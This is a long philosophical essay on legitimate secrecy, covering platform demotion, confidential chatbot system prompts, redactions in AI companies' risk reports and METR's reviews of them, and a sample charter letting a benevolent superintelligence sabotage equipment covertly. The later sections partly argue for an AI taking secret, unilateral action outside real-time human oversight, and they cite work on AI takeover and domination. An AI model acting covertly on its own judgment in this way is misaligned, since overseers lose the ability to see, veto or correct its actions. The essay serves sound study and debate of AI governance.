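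This is the same problem as with the police who never publish their checkpoint locations. People know about the policy but can't find out whether officials apply it evenly. Brown's argument is therefore strongest as a demand for later review, and he admits that published research might be enough to meet it. But he doubts that platforms will do the research, and would rather let all users see what a platform has done to any post or account. That would expose inconsistencies, but it would also show strangers that a platform had judged someone's post obscene or false, which that person may not want.

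Brown would allow some exceptions. If a 40-year-old man keeps sending friend requests to 14-year-olds, it seems a bad idea to tell him that the platform has penalized his account. Most demoted posts are nothing like this. The podcast UCL Uncovering Politics presents an argument, based on international human rights law, for demoting harmful posts instead of removing them, and the argument includes duties of transparency towards users. A platform can have good reasons to demote a post but no reason to hide the demotion from its author.

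The European Union has largely taken Brown's side. Article 17 of its Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when they remove or demote a post because it is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must mention any use of automated tools and explain how the user can contest the decision. The article exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which roughly means spam. But it is debatable whether the duty covers posts that Meta demotes while saying they don't violate its policies.

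Outside such laws, the platforms' authorization comes mainly from users who accept their terms. This authorization is weak because users can't refuse the clause on demotion while accepting the rest of the terms, and they have no vote when the company changes it. The limits are also vague. "Problematic content" excludes even less than "serious threats" did in the ruler's declaration about letters, and it is hard to think of an unpopular post that would clearly fall outside it.

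### Secrecy that protects the decision-maker

Platforms can reply that spammers would exploit anything they learned about moderation. Lenders and employers make a similar argument about the software they use to assess applicants. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine this defence, along with the claim that disclosure would expose trade secrets. They count behaviour as "gaming" only if it is socially undesirable and gets people results they don't deserve. By this definition, an applicant who learns that a lender penalizes late payments and starts paying on time isn't gaming.

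They argue that the people who design and use these systems are, to varying degrees, agents of the public, even in private companies. Secrecy may stop applicants from cheating, but it also hides the agents' own bias, waste and carelessness. Amazon, for example, developed software for screening CVs that systematically disadvantaged women. If a company refused to explain such software on the grounds that applicants would fill their CVs with the right words, it might well be right, but the refusal would also keep rejected women from discovering the bias. Sagar made a similar complaint about executives who judge their own need for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg add a way to test the excuse without revealing the secret.

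Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with an "error profile", which shows how often a system makes each kind of mistake and how those mistakes are distributed across groups. Suppose outside reviewers check 10,000 harmless posts from each of two political groups and find that a platform's spam filter demoted 100 from the first group and 600 from the second. A spammer couldn't use these figures to work out which words to avoid, but they show that the filter is six times as likely to demote a harmless post from the second group. Cofone and Strandburg would then presume that the platform must disclose more, unless it could justify the difference.

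A filter can also make far more mistakes of one kind than another. If it catches almost all spam but demotes thousands of harmless posts, the platform may have chosen a setting that saves itself trouble but harms its users. Cofone and Strandburg treat this imbalance as another reason to demand an explanation.

Cofone and Strandburg also want different disclosures for different audiences. People judged by a system need to know enough to correct mistakes, and the public needs to know how good its decisions are, but competitors may have no claim to the design. They conclude that when disclosure can be partial or come in stages, the range of justified secrecy is much narrower than people usually assume.

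The proposal works best when a system makes thousands of decisions by a standard that outsiders can apply. It is less useful when a platform demotes "problematic" posts, because reviewers first have to decide which demotions were mistakes, using a standard the platform wrote. Reviewers also cannot tell from an error rate whether a company was right to keep one particular fact secret.

### Chatbots with confidential instructions

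A business that builds a product on a chatbot usually gives the model a "system prompt", a set of instructions that customers don't see. A bank might tell its assistant to discuss only banking and to offer a better interest rate to customers who say they are leaving. If customers could read the second instruction, even those who planned to stay would say they were leaving to get the better rate.

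Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, in January 2026 and uses it to train its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes Anthropic from the "operators" who build products on Claude and from the users who talk to it. An operator may have Claude keep the operator's instructions confidential, but may not have it lie about them. Claude must also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. It must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

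So the bank's assistant may say that it has instructions it can't share, but not that it has none. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document that the company has since revised, also allowed a model to decline to reveal its instructions but not to lie about them. The idea in both documents is that an open refusal doesn't give anyone a false belief. Similarly, a police force can refuse to discuss its equipment without denying that it owns a Stingray.

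The distinction helps a customer who asks, but a customer who has never heard of system prompts won't ask. If the bank has told the assistant to recommend the bank's own mortgages first, she may take that advice as impartial and be misled without the assistant denying anything. The instructions are a deep secret to her, though only a shallow one to someone who knows how companies build chatbots. The constitution also forbids creating false impressions through selective framing, which might require the assistant to mention the bank's preference. Claude has to judge whether it does.

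Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to strict rules. They acknowledge that clear rules are more transparent and predictable, and make violations easier to identify, but think that rules often fail in unforeseen situations. They think rules make most sense where mistakes have severe consequences or where a model's judgment may not be reliable enough. This may be a sensible way to train an assistant, but it makes the limits of permitted concealment harder to check. A user who has seen the instructions can easily recognize a false denial, but would find it harder to show that Claude misjudged what it should have volunteered.

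Even if a rule were exact, users would learn from it only what Anthropic intends. A police officer can decide to obey the law that sets out what he may do, but training may fail to give a model the behaviour its developer wants. Askell and Carlsmith warn that Claude won't always live up to the constitution. Anthropic promises to report such differences, for example in its published technical reports on its models. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, but some specialized models don't fully fit it, so users who want to rely on these rules must know which model they are talking to.

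Anthropic wrote the rules and can revise them, and the operator decides what to keep confidential. Users can only accept the arrangement or go elsewhere, so they have no more authorized it than they have hidden moderation. Later review is also weak, because the constitution sets no date by which operators must publish their instructions. A bank's customer may never learn whether the bank's assistant kept to the published rules. This hardly matters if the assistant was instructed to discuss only banking. But if it was instructed to favour certain products, a regulator could inspect the prompts without publishing them, as Cofone and Strandburg's idea of different audiences suggests.

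### Safety reports with declared gaps

AI companies also withhold parts of their reports on the dangers of their own models. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) told readers that it had removed some text, either because it would have directly increased the risk of misuse or because it would have revealed commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The company showed the full text to an internal team and to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

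This meets two of Gutmann and Thompson's demands fairly well. Readers know that something is missing and roughly why, and someone outside the company has seen the missing material. But to apply the second reason, Anthropic has to weigh the public benefit of a passage against its own commercial interest. Cofone and Strandburg would not accept such a claim without scrutiny, even from an honest company.

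METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show that readers can know evidence is missing without knowing how it would change their conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that catastrophic harm from the company's models was unlikely, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. But examples omitted from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would have known about the omissions, but not that they pointed towards weaker monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

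Readers of the public version also learned less about the speed of AI research than readers of the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic publicly described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but hid how close to two and how uncertain it was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

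Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the private version of the report. The later review drew on much more internal data, which Anthropic shared for a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a serious reason for anyone worried about a race between companies, but withholding the information also suits a company that wants to stay ahead.

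This time METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Senator Wyden had no comparable freedom when Clapper gave his false answer about surveillance. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR also stated that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers who trust METR can therefore infer that redactions without such a note weren't important to its conclusions.

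The arrangement has limits that Sagar would recognize. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. Other experts might have helped, but they couldn't see it. METR also depends on companies for access, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

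METR also can't authorize the secrecy on the public's behalf, because the public didn't choose METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the scope of redactions among the changes the company had made to its safety policy since its previous report. A company that can change the limits of its own secrecy is in a similar position to the ruler in the city before it had an assembly. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary for METR's assessment to be published at all, but also suggests, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. If legislators kept the evidence confidential, they could judge it without giving it to competitors. They could also decide by law what AI companies may withhold in future.

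Anthropic could also set a date for releasing what it removed, so that readers could check whether METR had described the missing evidence fairly. Details of how Anthropic trained its models in 2026 will probably be worth much less to competitors in a few years. Instructions for misuse might need a later release date.

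## A superintelligence that declares where it will act unseen

The rules AI companies publish today mostly concern what a company or its chatbot may leave unsaid. A declared zone would also cover actions, so a superintelligence could break a machine or delay a shipment within it without telling anyone at the time.

Only some kinds of AI could use such a zone. In a 2014 book on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished oracles, which only answer questions, from genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next one, and sovereigns, which act on their own judgment. *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the relevant chapter, quotes his definition of a sovereign as having an "open-ended mandate" to pursue wide-ranging aims that may lie far in the future. A sovereign needn't rule anyone. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the book, counts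 even an AI that works in an office and never takes over the world. A declared zone makes most sense for a sovereign, because when a genie acts, at least the person who gave the command knows about it.

### Writers who came near the idea

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed how a superintelligence should help people in several blog posts from 2008 and 2009. In *Free to Optimize*, he notes that courts follow precedent so that people can predict the consequences of their choices and plan around them. He suggests that a superintelligence could similarly give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise leave them alone. People would pray to a superintelligence that granted individual favours, whereas nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because they know it makes no exceptions. Yudkowsky wanted a world "free of meddling gods". In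 *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines the superintelligence fading into the background and eventually vanishing when people no longer need it, but he adds that programmers shouldn't build this preference of his into it directly.

A declared zone only partly fits this picture. Its limits would be a stable public rule, but each intervention would still be invisible meddling.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies while people worked out how to safely create something more powerful. It would have a fixed list of goals and be required to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. It would also be strongly inhibited from doing anything whose results most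 people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.

This is close to a declared zone, since the AI would have set purposes and a final date. But the inhibition relies on hypothetical consent, because the AI itself would estimate what most people would oppose, and nothing in the list requires it to tell them afterwards what it did. The wiki entry *nanny ai* also reports a technical objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making such a system safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly AI. A declared zone has the same difficulty, because it is useful only if the system reliably stays inside it.

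The most detailed picture of openly acknowledged secret help comes from fiction. Iain M. Banks's novels depict the Culture, a civilization of thirty trillion people and machines who, he explains in *A few notes on The Culture*, cooperate without exploiting one another. Its most powerful AIs are called Minds. Its covert service, Special Circumstances, interferes in other societies. *A Political History of the Future* (2018) describes the service's methods as ranging from gentle nudges towards better government to coups and civil wars. Citizens can know that the service exists without knowing what it is doing at any moment.

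The societies that Special Circumstances interferes with may not know even that, so it can be a deep secret to them while being a shallow one to the people it works for. Gutmann and Thompson, by contrast, had in mind citizens who both authorize a secret power and live under it.

A critical essay, *the culture novels as a dystopia*, argues that the Minds must secretly shape their own citizens, by propaganda or genetic changes, because so many free people would never be so alike. On this reading, Special Circumstances is a sham, since the Minds could do its work better themselves. The author admits to reading the novels against their obvious meaning, and Banks may simply have wanted human heroes. But the essay points to a real risk for any declared zone: people who have heard about one set of secrets may assume there are no others.

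None of these writers defends a declared zone. The version below combines Yudkowsky's public rules, Goertzel's final date and Banks's acknowledged secret service with limits from the democratic debate about secrecy.

### A sample charter

Suppose that a superintelligence is benevolent and obeys the following charter, and leave aside for now who could legitimately grant it one.

1. The system must act openly except where this charter allows secrecy.
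2. It may act in secret only to stop a single attack or accident that would probably kill at least 1,000 people, and only if open action or a confidential warning to the police would probably fail.
3. It may delay, disable or destroy equipment, materials and software that would help to cause the deaths. It must choose the least damaging method that is likely to work.
4. It may not injure or threaten anyone, make false statements, fabricate evidence or use hidden persuasion. It may not interfere with elections, courts, the press or lawful political activity.
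5. It may refuse to say whether it caused a particular event, but it may never lie about the zone.
6. It may not act in secret to influence any decision about this charter.
7. It may carry out at most twelve secret interventions a year.
8. Before each intervention, it must place its evidence, its plan and the alternatives it rejected in a sealed archive that it can't alter. Independent human reviewers may open any record at any time.
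9. It must publish each record as soon as this would no longer endanger anyone, and within five years at the latest. It may leave out only instructions that would help someone repeat the attack. If anyone innocent gets the blame for an intervention, it must clear them at once.
10. Every January, it must publish the number of interventions in the previous year and the number that the reviewers judged mistaken.
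11. The charter expires after three years unless the people's representatives renew it, and they may revoke it sooner by a simple majority. In either case, the system must end all secret action within a day, remove its hidden access to machines and open the archive to the representatives.

The numbers are only illustrative, but some of the terms need explaining. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a survey of reasons why influence may be wrong, distinguishes between hiding the intent to influence someone and hiding the means. The charter makes both public in general terms, but a person whose machine breaks down knows neither the intent nor the means in his own case. The survey also helps to define "hidden persuasion". Its list of ways to bypass people's reason includes burying relevant information under irrelevant information, exploiting group pressure and repeating a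 claim until people believe it. A superintelligence would probably be very good at all of these.

Even a permitted intervention misleads people, because someone who finds a broken machine will probably put it down to chance. The ban on false statements doesn't prevent this, but it does forbid the system from denying that it broke the machine if asked. If the system refuses to answer instead, it must also refuse when a breakdown really was an accident, or its refusals would reveal which breakdowns it caused.

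The cap helps to keep ordinary explanations reliable. If the world's laboratories have 100,000 freezer failures a year, the system can have caused fewer than one in 8,000 of them, so a scientist whose freezer fails can sensibly call an engineer. Without a cap, she might wonder whether the system had caused each failure. But a thirteenth plot in the same year could be as deadly as the first twelve, and the system would have to deal with it openly unless the representatives had already raised the limit.

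Bostrom suggested that a genie or sovereign might preview its actions by describing them beforehand. The sealed record is a preview that only the reviewers can read. As *Superintelligence 15* points out, a preview of something complicated has to leave a lot out, so a system that misunderstands what people care about may omit the detail that would have alarmed them. This matters less for a broken freezer than for a plan to reform a country, which is a good reason to keep the permitted means simple.

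### Four ways to deal with a pathogen

Suppose four people in a laboratory have engineered a virus that would probably kill tens of thousands. They plan to release it on Friday, and a superintelligence finds out on Monday. One of the four is always beside the freezer that holds the only samples, ready to release the virus if anyone comes. On Tuesday night the freezer quietly fails, and by morning the virus is useless.

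The superintelligence arranged the failure, either under the charter or without ever declaring that it does such things. It could instead have had a policy of never intervening, or of announcing each intervention as it happens.

| Design | What people know before | What they know during | What they know after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | That the system won't interfere | Nothing until people fall ill | That there was an attack, and perhaps that the system could have stopped it |
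| Open intervention | That it may interfere and will say so | That it is acting against this laboratory, which the plotters also learn | The whole story, straight away |
| Declared zone | That it may secretly disable equipment to prevent mass deaths, and within what limits | The plotters know only that their freezer has failed; the public knows nothing, but reviewers can read the plan | The year's total in January, and the full record within five years |
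| Fully covert intervention | Nothing, or that it never interferes | The plotters know only that their freezer has failed | Nothing, unless someone finds out |

Both secret designs stop the attack. If the system did nothing, the attack would go ahead, and if it announced what it was doing, the plotter beside the freezer would release the virus at once. But this example favors secrecy unusually strongly. If the plotters all went home at night, the police could raid the empty laboratory and explain themselves the next day, and the charter would require the system to leave the raid to them.

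Breaking the freezer also leaves the plotters free to start again. Once the virus is harmless, the system can give its evidence to the police, who can arrest the plotters openly. The record may then be safe to publish within weeks. The system would need years of secrecy only if publication would endanger someone, for example by showing other plotters how to avoid detection.

The declaration gives plotters a warning that fully covert action would not. Those who have read the charter may keep samples in three freezers in different cities. Others may give up because they can't tell whether the system has already found them. It is hard to say which effect would be larger, and people willing to die for a cause may be difficult to deter.

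The declaration is most valuable when the system is wrong. Suppose the four people were developing a vaccine. Under fully covert intervention, they lose a year's work and never learn why. Under the charter, a reviewer may notice the mistake within days. The scientists will see the record within five years and can then seek compensation. If they dismiss the technician who serviced the freezer, the system must clear him immediately, even though this reveals what it did.

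### A dangerous political movement

Suppose a legal political movement is growing quickly and its leaders talk about driving out a minority. The system estimates a 60% chance that the movement will start a civil war within ten years and kill 50,000 people. It could quietly weaken the movement by losing a donor's emails, making its videos harder to find and encouraging two of its leaders to quarrel.

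This is the sort of work Special Circumstances does. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva describes the service as a response to the temptation to use illiberal means for liberal ends. The purpose clause might not forbid such work, because the system could argue that a civil war is an attack that would probably kill more than 1,000 people. The list of forbidden means still rules it out, because the list protects lawful political activity and bans hidden persuasion, whatever the purpose. If the movement also wants to abolish the charter, secretly weakening the movement would also break the rule against influencing decisions about the zone.

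If the forecast is right, people may die because of a strict ban. But a forecast about a freezer full of virus is much easier to check than one about a country's next ten years. Reviewers can test a sample of the virus, but if the movement collapses, nobody can test whether it would have started a war. Banks told Roberts (2014) that the Culture had to be able to prove statistically, "rather than simply assert", that its interference generally did good. Published totals alone couldn't prove this, because they don't show what would have happened otherwise. Banks also imagined such forecasts going wrong. According to a review in Strange Horizons, his novel *Look to Windward* is built on an intervention that failed despite the Culture's good intentions and the intelligence of its Minds.

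Under the charter, the answer is different if some members of the movement build a bomb to kill 2,000 people at a festival. The system may secretly disable the detonator if warning the police would fail, because the bomb is equipment for an attack and planting it is not lawful politics. But secrecy could help the movement, since voters would not learn before the next election that some of its members had planned a massacre. The charter therefore requires publication as soon as it is safe, and within five years at the latest.

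If the bombers' target is the assembly that is about to vote on renewing the charter, the system must not act in secret. It has to warn the members openly, even if the bombers hear the warning too. This rule makes the assembly slightly less safe, but without it the system could secretly intervene in the vote whenever it found a danger nearby.

### Accidents that never happen

A superintelligence might also foresee that a lorry will hit a woman as she cycles home. If it holds a traffic light on red for four more seconds, she will get home safely and never know. It could do this for thousands of people every day.

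The charter forbids the system from secretly saving the cyclist, although the means are gentle and the benefit is enormous. One death is far below the threshold of 1,000, and the system can't add up separate accidents to reach it, because the charter requires a single event. The cap would also limit the system to twelve cyclists. Most importantly, the system has open alternatives, such as redesigning the junction or warning her.

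An example in *Free to Optimize* helps explain why someone might want a threshold, even though it may seem callous to let a cyclist die because of one. An AI wants you to have at least a million dollars and predicts that you will earn $999,750 by your own efforts, so it gives you $250. Although you seem to have earned nearly all of the money yourself, your work made no difference to the result, because the AI would have given you the whole million if you had done nothing. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI that gave you a flat million and then left you alone would interfere less, because every dollar you earned would add to your total. Similarly, a cyclist still has a reason to look both ways at a safer junction, but her care is pointless if a hidden guardian always gets her home.

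People who expect reliable help may also stop looking after themselves. Yudkowsky considers whether a helper could avoid this by pretending that it won't help, and remarks that the trick didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, former heads of the US central bank. A superintelligence might deceive people more successfully, but he thinks they can reasonably want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. Declaring a zone for accidents would remove the deception, but it would also tell everyone that a guardian would protect them even if they were careless.

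These arguments are weaker when the victim is a small child, who doesn't yet make many decisions about her own life. Many adults would also gladly give up some independence to stay alive, and the system could openly offer them protection. A cyclist could even ask it to protect her without telling her each time, much as you might ask Smith to keep your birthday arrangements secret. Her request would allow the system to fix a loose brake cable on her own bicycle, but not to change a traffic light, because that would also delay drivers who never asked for anything.

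## Whether the democratic argument carries over to a superintelligence

Suppose the superintelligence keeps its charter to the letter. It might still have no right to act in secret, because Gutmann and Thompson wrote their criterion for human officials. Their argument relies on several facts about such officials and the people they serve:

- Voters can remove officials and put others in their place.
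- Citizens have a real choice before a power takes effect.
- Someone reviews secret acts afterwards, and abuse has consequences.
- Courts, legislators, journalists and rival parties have the means and the motive to check officials.
- Officials aren't so much cleverer than everyone else that nobody can follow their reasons.

The closest published test of a similar arrangement is Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). It concerns a superintelligence with a limited constitutional mandate, which people can override and must periodically renew. The paper doesn't discuss secret action, but it also assumes that the system is at least trying to fulfil its mandate. Rost finds that the arrangement fails four of six tests (legitimacy, freedom from domination, staying within its scope, and resilience if the system breaks down) for structural reasons. Several of these failures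 arise because governors and governed no longer have roughly comparable minds.

### Testing the five assumptions

Removing the system from its secret role is easy if it keeps its word, since the representatives only have to vote, but replacing it is harder. Legislators who dislike a central bank's policy can appoint governors with other views, but Rost points out that nothing comparable exists for an agent that isn't a person. A dismissed official also loses his files and staff, whereas the system would keep all its abilities and merely stop using some of them. It would resemble Cincinnatus, who became dictator of Rome in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. But a superintelligence would step down only because it was willing to, whereas Rost thinks such dictators did so partly because their advantage over other Romans was limited and staying would have hurt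 them politically.

The system could offer a better choice in advance than most governments do, by publishing its exact terms and answering every question about them. But the charter covers attacks that would probably kill at least 1,000 people each, so refusing to let the system stop twelve a year could mean accepting 12,000 or more deaths annually. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that consent has moral force only if people have a reasonable alternative. He is discussing the terms of digital platforms, but the point applies here too. Voters would still have a real choice despite the possible deaths, since the plotters create the danger. The system would undermine that choice if it also refused to warn cities of floods until it got its secret powers. For the vote to be fair, it must promise the same open help whatever the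 result.

Later votes may be harder to refuse than the first. Rost describes how a limited mandate can grow because its boundary was unclear, because a crisis led the system to exceed it, or because legislators gave the system more work after seeing it succeed. A threshold of 1,000 deaths is fairly clear, and a system that keeps its word won't exceed its mandate in a crisis. But the charter doesn't prevent legislators from repeatedly extending the mandate, because each extension would be a proper vote.

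A superintelligence could keep more complete records for later review than any intelligence agency, and it wouldn't destroy them. Imposing consequences is harder, because nobody can fine or imprison it, and the only penalty is to narrow or end its powers. Reviewers must also be able to tell when a penalty is due. Rost notes that a central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its leaders. Openness, questioning and sanctions can make up for one another in that case because the legislators understand monetary policy well enough to judge the results. If overseers can't judge an agent's performance at all, all three weaken.

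No court or newspaper could match a superintelligence in ability, but an assembly doesn't need great ability to reject a proposal. In *Dispersing Power within the State*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) recounts how only Roman magistrates could propose laws, but citizen assemblies had to approve them, and ordinary people could appeal to one of ten tribunes against an official's action. These checks depended more on each body's legal powers than on its members' talents. However, a human assembly overseeing a superintelligence would lack the ability to discover what it should object to.

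Other superintelligences with different aims might help, as Rost suggests. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) also mentions that AI systems could build institutions to limit one another's power over people. But the systems might share the same mistakes, or find it easier to cooperate with one another than with humans. Citizens would also have to rely on what one system reports about another.

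The last assumption, that people can follow officials' reasons, seems at first to fail for a superintelligence. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people might be able to read with better tools, from incomprehensible reasoning, which no human could follow even with full access. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a diligent reader can follow it because she and the judge think in much the same way. Rost expects a superintelligence's reasoning to be incomprehensible, because restricting it to reasons people can follow would remove the advantage that made it useful.

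This seems too strong for something like the freezer full of virus. Humans may be unable to follow how the system found four plotters among billions of people, but once it has found them, a microbiologist can test a sample and a detective can read their messages. The charter could forbid any secret act whose justification human reviewers can't check for themselves. The system then couldn't act secretly against some real threats, but it would keep much of its advantage in finding threats.

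### The case for a declared zone

With these changes, a declared zone might satisfy Gutmann and Thompson's four clauses better than any government has. People would know that the secret power existed, vote on its terms before anyone used it, and later read what the system had done. British voters, by contrast, learned about their government's bulk data collection many years after it began. The zone avoids deep secrecy while keeping protections that would fail if they were made public.

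Firm public limits also help people plan. A scientist knows that nobody will secretly tamper with her freezer over a political quarrel, and a party organizer knows that the system won't lose his emails. Neither could rely on this if intervention were fully covert.

A benevolent system also lacks the usual motives for abusing secrecy. Officials hide things to win elections, protect friends or avoid embarrassment, and much of Sagar's distrust of the executive comes from this. A system without these motives has less reason to exaggerate a threat or hide a mistake. It could still make honest mistakes, so reviewers would be necessary.

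### Living under a kind master

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill answered a similar argument that people used to make about kings, that despotism would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. Mill grants a despot who is both good and "all-seeing", and describes the result as "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". He argues that people who have no say in public affairs stop thinking about them. Even if the despot allowed free discussion and local self-government, the people would know that they held their freedom "on sufferance".

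Mill accepted a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, if the dictator used his power to remove obstacles to the nation's freedom. Twelve secret acts a year would leave people in charge of nearly all their own affairs, so passivity is a minor worry unless the zone of secret action grows. But people would still depend on the system's willingness to respect its limits.

Pettit's theory of freedom explains why that matters. On his view, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the agent to take account of the other's interests as the other sees them. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a benevolent superintelligence and concludes that we would be its pets. Power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to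 reason", meaning that the powerful must justify themselves and people can stop them if they aren't convinced. Sparrow argues that a system able to harm us if it wanted to would dominate us, even if it was certain never to want to.

But a superintelligence would have this power even if it renounced all secret action, so the charter doesn't create it. Sparrow's argument is therefore a reason not to build a superintelligence, which is the conclusion he draws. Looking at what citizens in a democracy do to control their government helps show that secret action makes things worse.

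Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares citizens to both authors and editors. They act as authors when they choose policies or representatives, and as editors when they challenge what the government then does. A newspaper editor has some control even over an article she leaves alone, because she could have changed it. Writers who expect her to object will censor themselves, and sometimes she rejects or rewrites a piece. She also issues guidelines so that she has fewer bad articles to deal with.

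The charter is a good set of guidelines, and reviewers have some influence because the prospect of review can affect the system's plans. But they can't stop an intervention, much like an editor who may read every article but can't hold one back. Ordinary citizens are in an even weaker position, since they may have to wait five years to read the plan. The charter should at least let the reviewers veto a plan.

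It also matters who writes the charter. Pettit quotes the eighteenth-century English radical John Trenchard, who said that nations are free when their magistrates "act by Rules prescribed them by the People". If the system drafts the charter and the assembly merely signs it, the assembly is its author in name only. The people's representatives should write the terms themselves, though they could openly ask the system for advice.

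### Lazar's demand for publicity

Lazar also demands publicity, but he doesn't rely on Pettit's idea of freedom. He thinks eliminating the possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable. He asks what power is for, how the powerful use it and who has the right to use it. Stopping mass murder is an excellent answer to the first question but doesn't answer the other two. When someone uses power to govern and the stakes are high, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the power is legitimate and properly authorized.

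To show why, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and tells only them, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. The town did decide to have constables, but he can't show that he is one, and Lazar concludes that the attempt to give him authority has failed. A superintelligence that broke a freezer would be in much the same position if nobody could ever connect its act with the charter.

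This doesn't rule out every secret. Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community, and not only to the people their decisions affect. An army that uses AI against an enemy doesn't have to explain its decisions to the enemy, but it must explain them in a secure setting to the civilian population's elected representatives. He also allows that it may sometimes be enough to explain how a system makes decisions rather than explain each one, and that legitimacy comes in degrees.

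A declared zone could meet much of this demand, but the charter as written falls short. It opens the archive to independent reviewers but doesn't say who chooses them, and elected representatives get access only after the power has ended. Representatives, including some from the opposition, should be able to read the records while the system is still using the power. They also need to understand what they read, which is another reason to limit secret action to cases that people can check.

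### What defenders can say

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. A perfectly good God could also interfere in our lives in ways we can't control, so the same reasoning would give us grounds to hope that God doesn't exist. Luck suggests that we should want "optimal" freedom, which allows for a power that interferes only when it is right to do so. In one of his examples, a decadent future humanity sets out to destroy alien civilizations that might threaten its luxury, and surely it would be better if a superintelligence could stop this.

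This shows that a power people can't control might sometimes do good. But Luck stipulates that the power interferes only for the right reasons, and he says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would meet that condition. His example also doesn't require secrecy, since the system could stop the attack openly. He compares its power to that of parents over children, but acknowledges that adults don't need the same protection.

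A defender could make a better argument from Pettit's own premises. The four people with the virus also have uncontrolled power over tens of thousands of others. In a passage Luck quotes, Pettit wants the state to counter domination by private parties as well as to limit its own. A narrow zone with a human veto might therefore reduce domination overall, compared with leaving the plotters alone. How much it helps depends on how well the veto's holders can use it.

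Defenders can also appeal to results. On Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People don't need to understand how it reasons, but they need to be able to judge its record. Rost calls this the most promising route to legitimacy for a governing AI. Lazar accepts that a patient may prefer an unexplained treatment that works better, because researchers can test it in trials and doctors usually share the patient's aims. But a proper trial of secret protection would mean letting randomly chosen attacks go ahead, and without one, citizens have to judge from whatever they can see.

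### Who stopped the attacks?

Suppose people plan 100 attacks over ten years. The system secretly stops 90 of them, which is within its limit of twelve a year. Of the other ten, two fail unaided and eight succeed. Trials and investigations eventually reveal all 100 plots, but not why 92 of them failed, so citizens don't know that the system stopped 90. They may decide that the police are brilliant or the plotters incompetent, and re-elect a minister who played no part in stopping the attacks. Pozen expects this kind of misunderstanding from deep secrets, and it can happen here even though people know that some secret help exists.

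Publishing the total corrects citizens' overall view of how much they depend on the system. If they know that it stopped 90 plots, they can work out that only two failed without its help, and that eight of the ten it left alone succeeded. If this dependence worries them, they can spend more on the police.

But people can't tell from the total which failures the system caused. Suppose detectives stopped one of the two plots that the system didn't, after months of undercover work. They can describe what they did, but they can't prove that the system hadn't already disabled the bomb. A failure picked at random has a 98% chance of being the system's work, so people may give the detectives no credit. Before the total came out, the police got too much credit for the plots the system stopped, but the detectives got the credit they deserved.

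The total also doesn't show how much difference the system made. If the 90 plots were like the other ten, 18 of them would have failed anyway, and the system prevented 72 successful attacks. The true figure may be higher, because the charter allows secrecy only when open action or a warning to the police would probably fail. Citizens would need to know more about each plot to estimate it.

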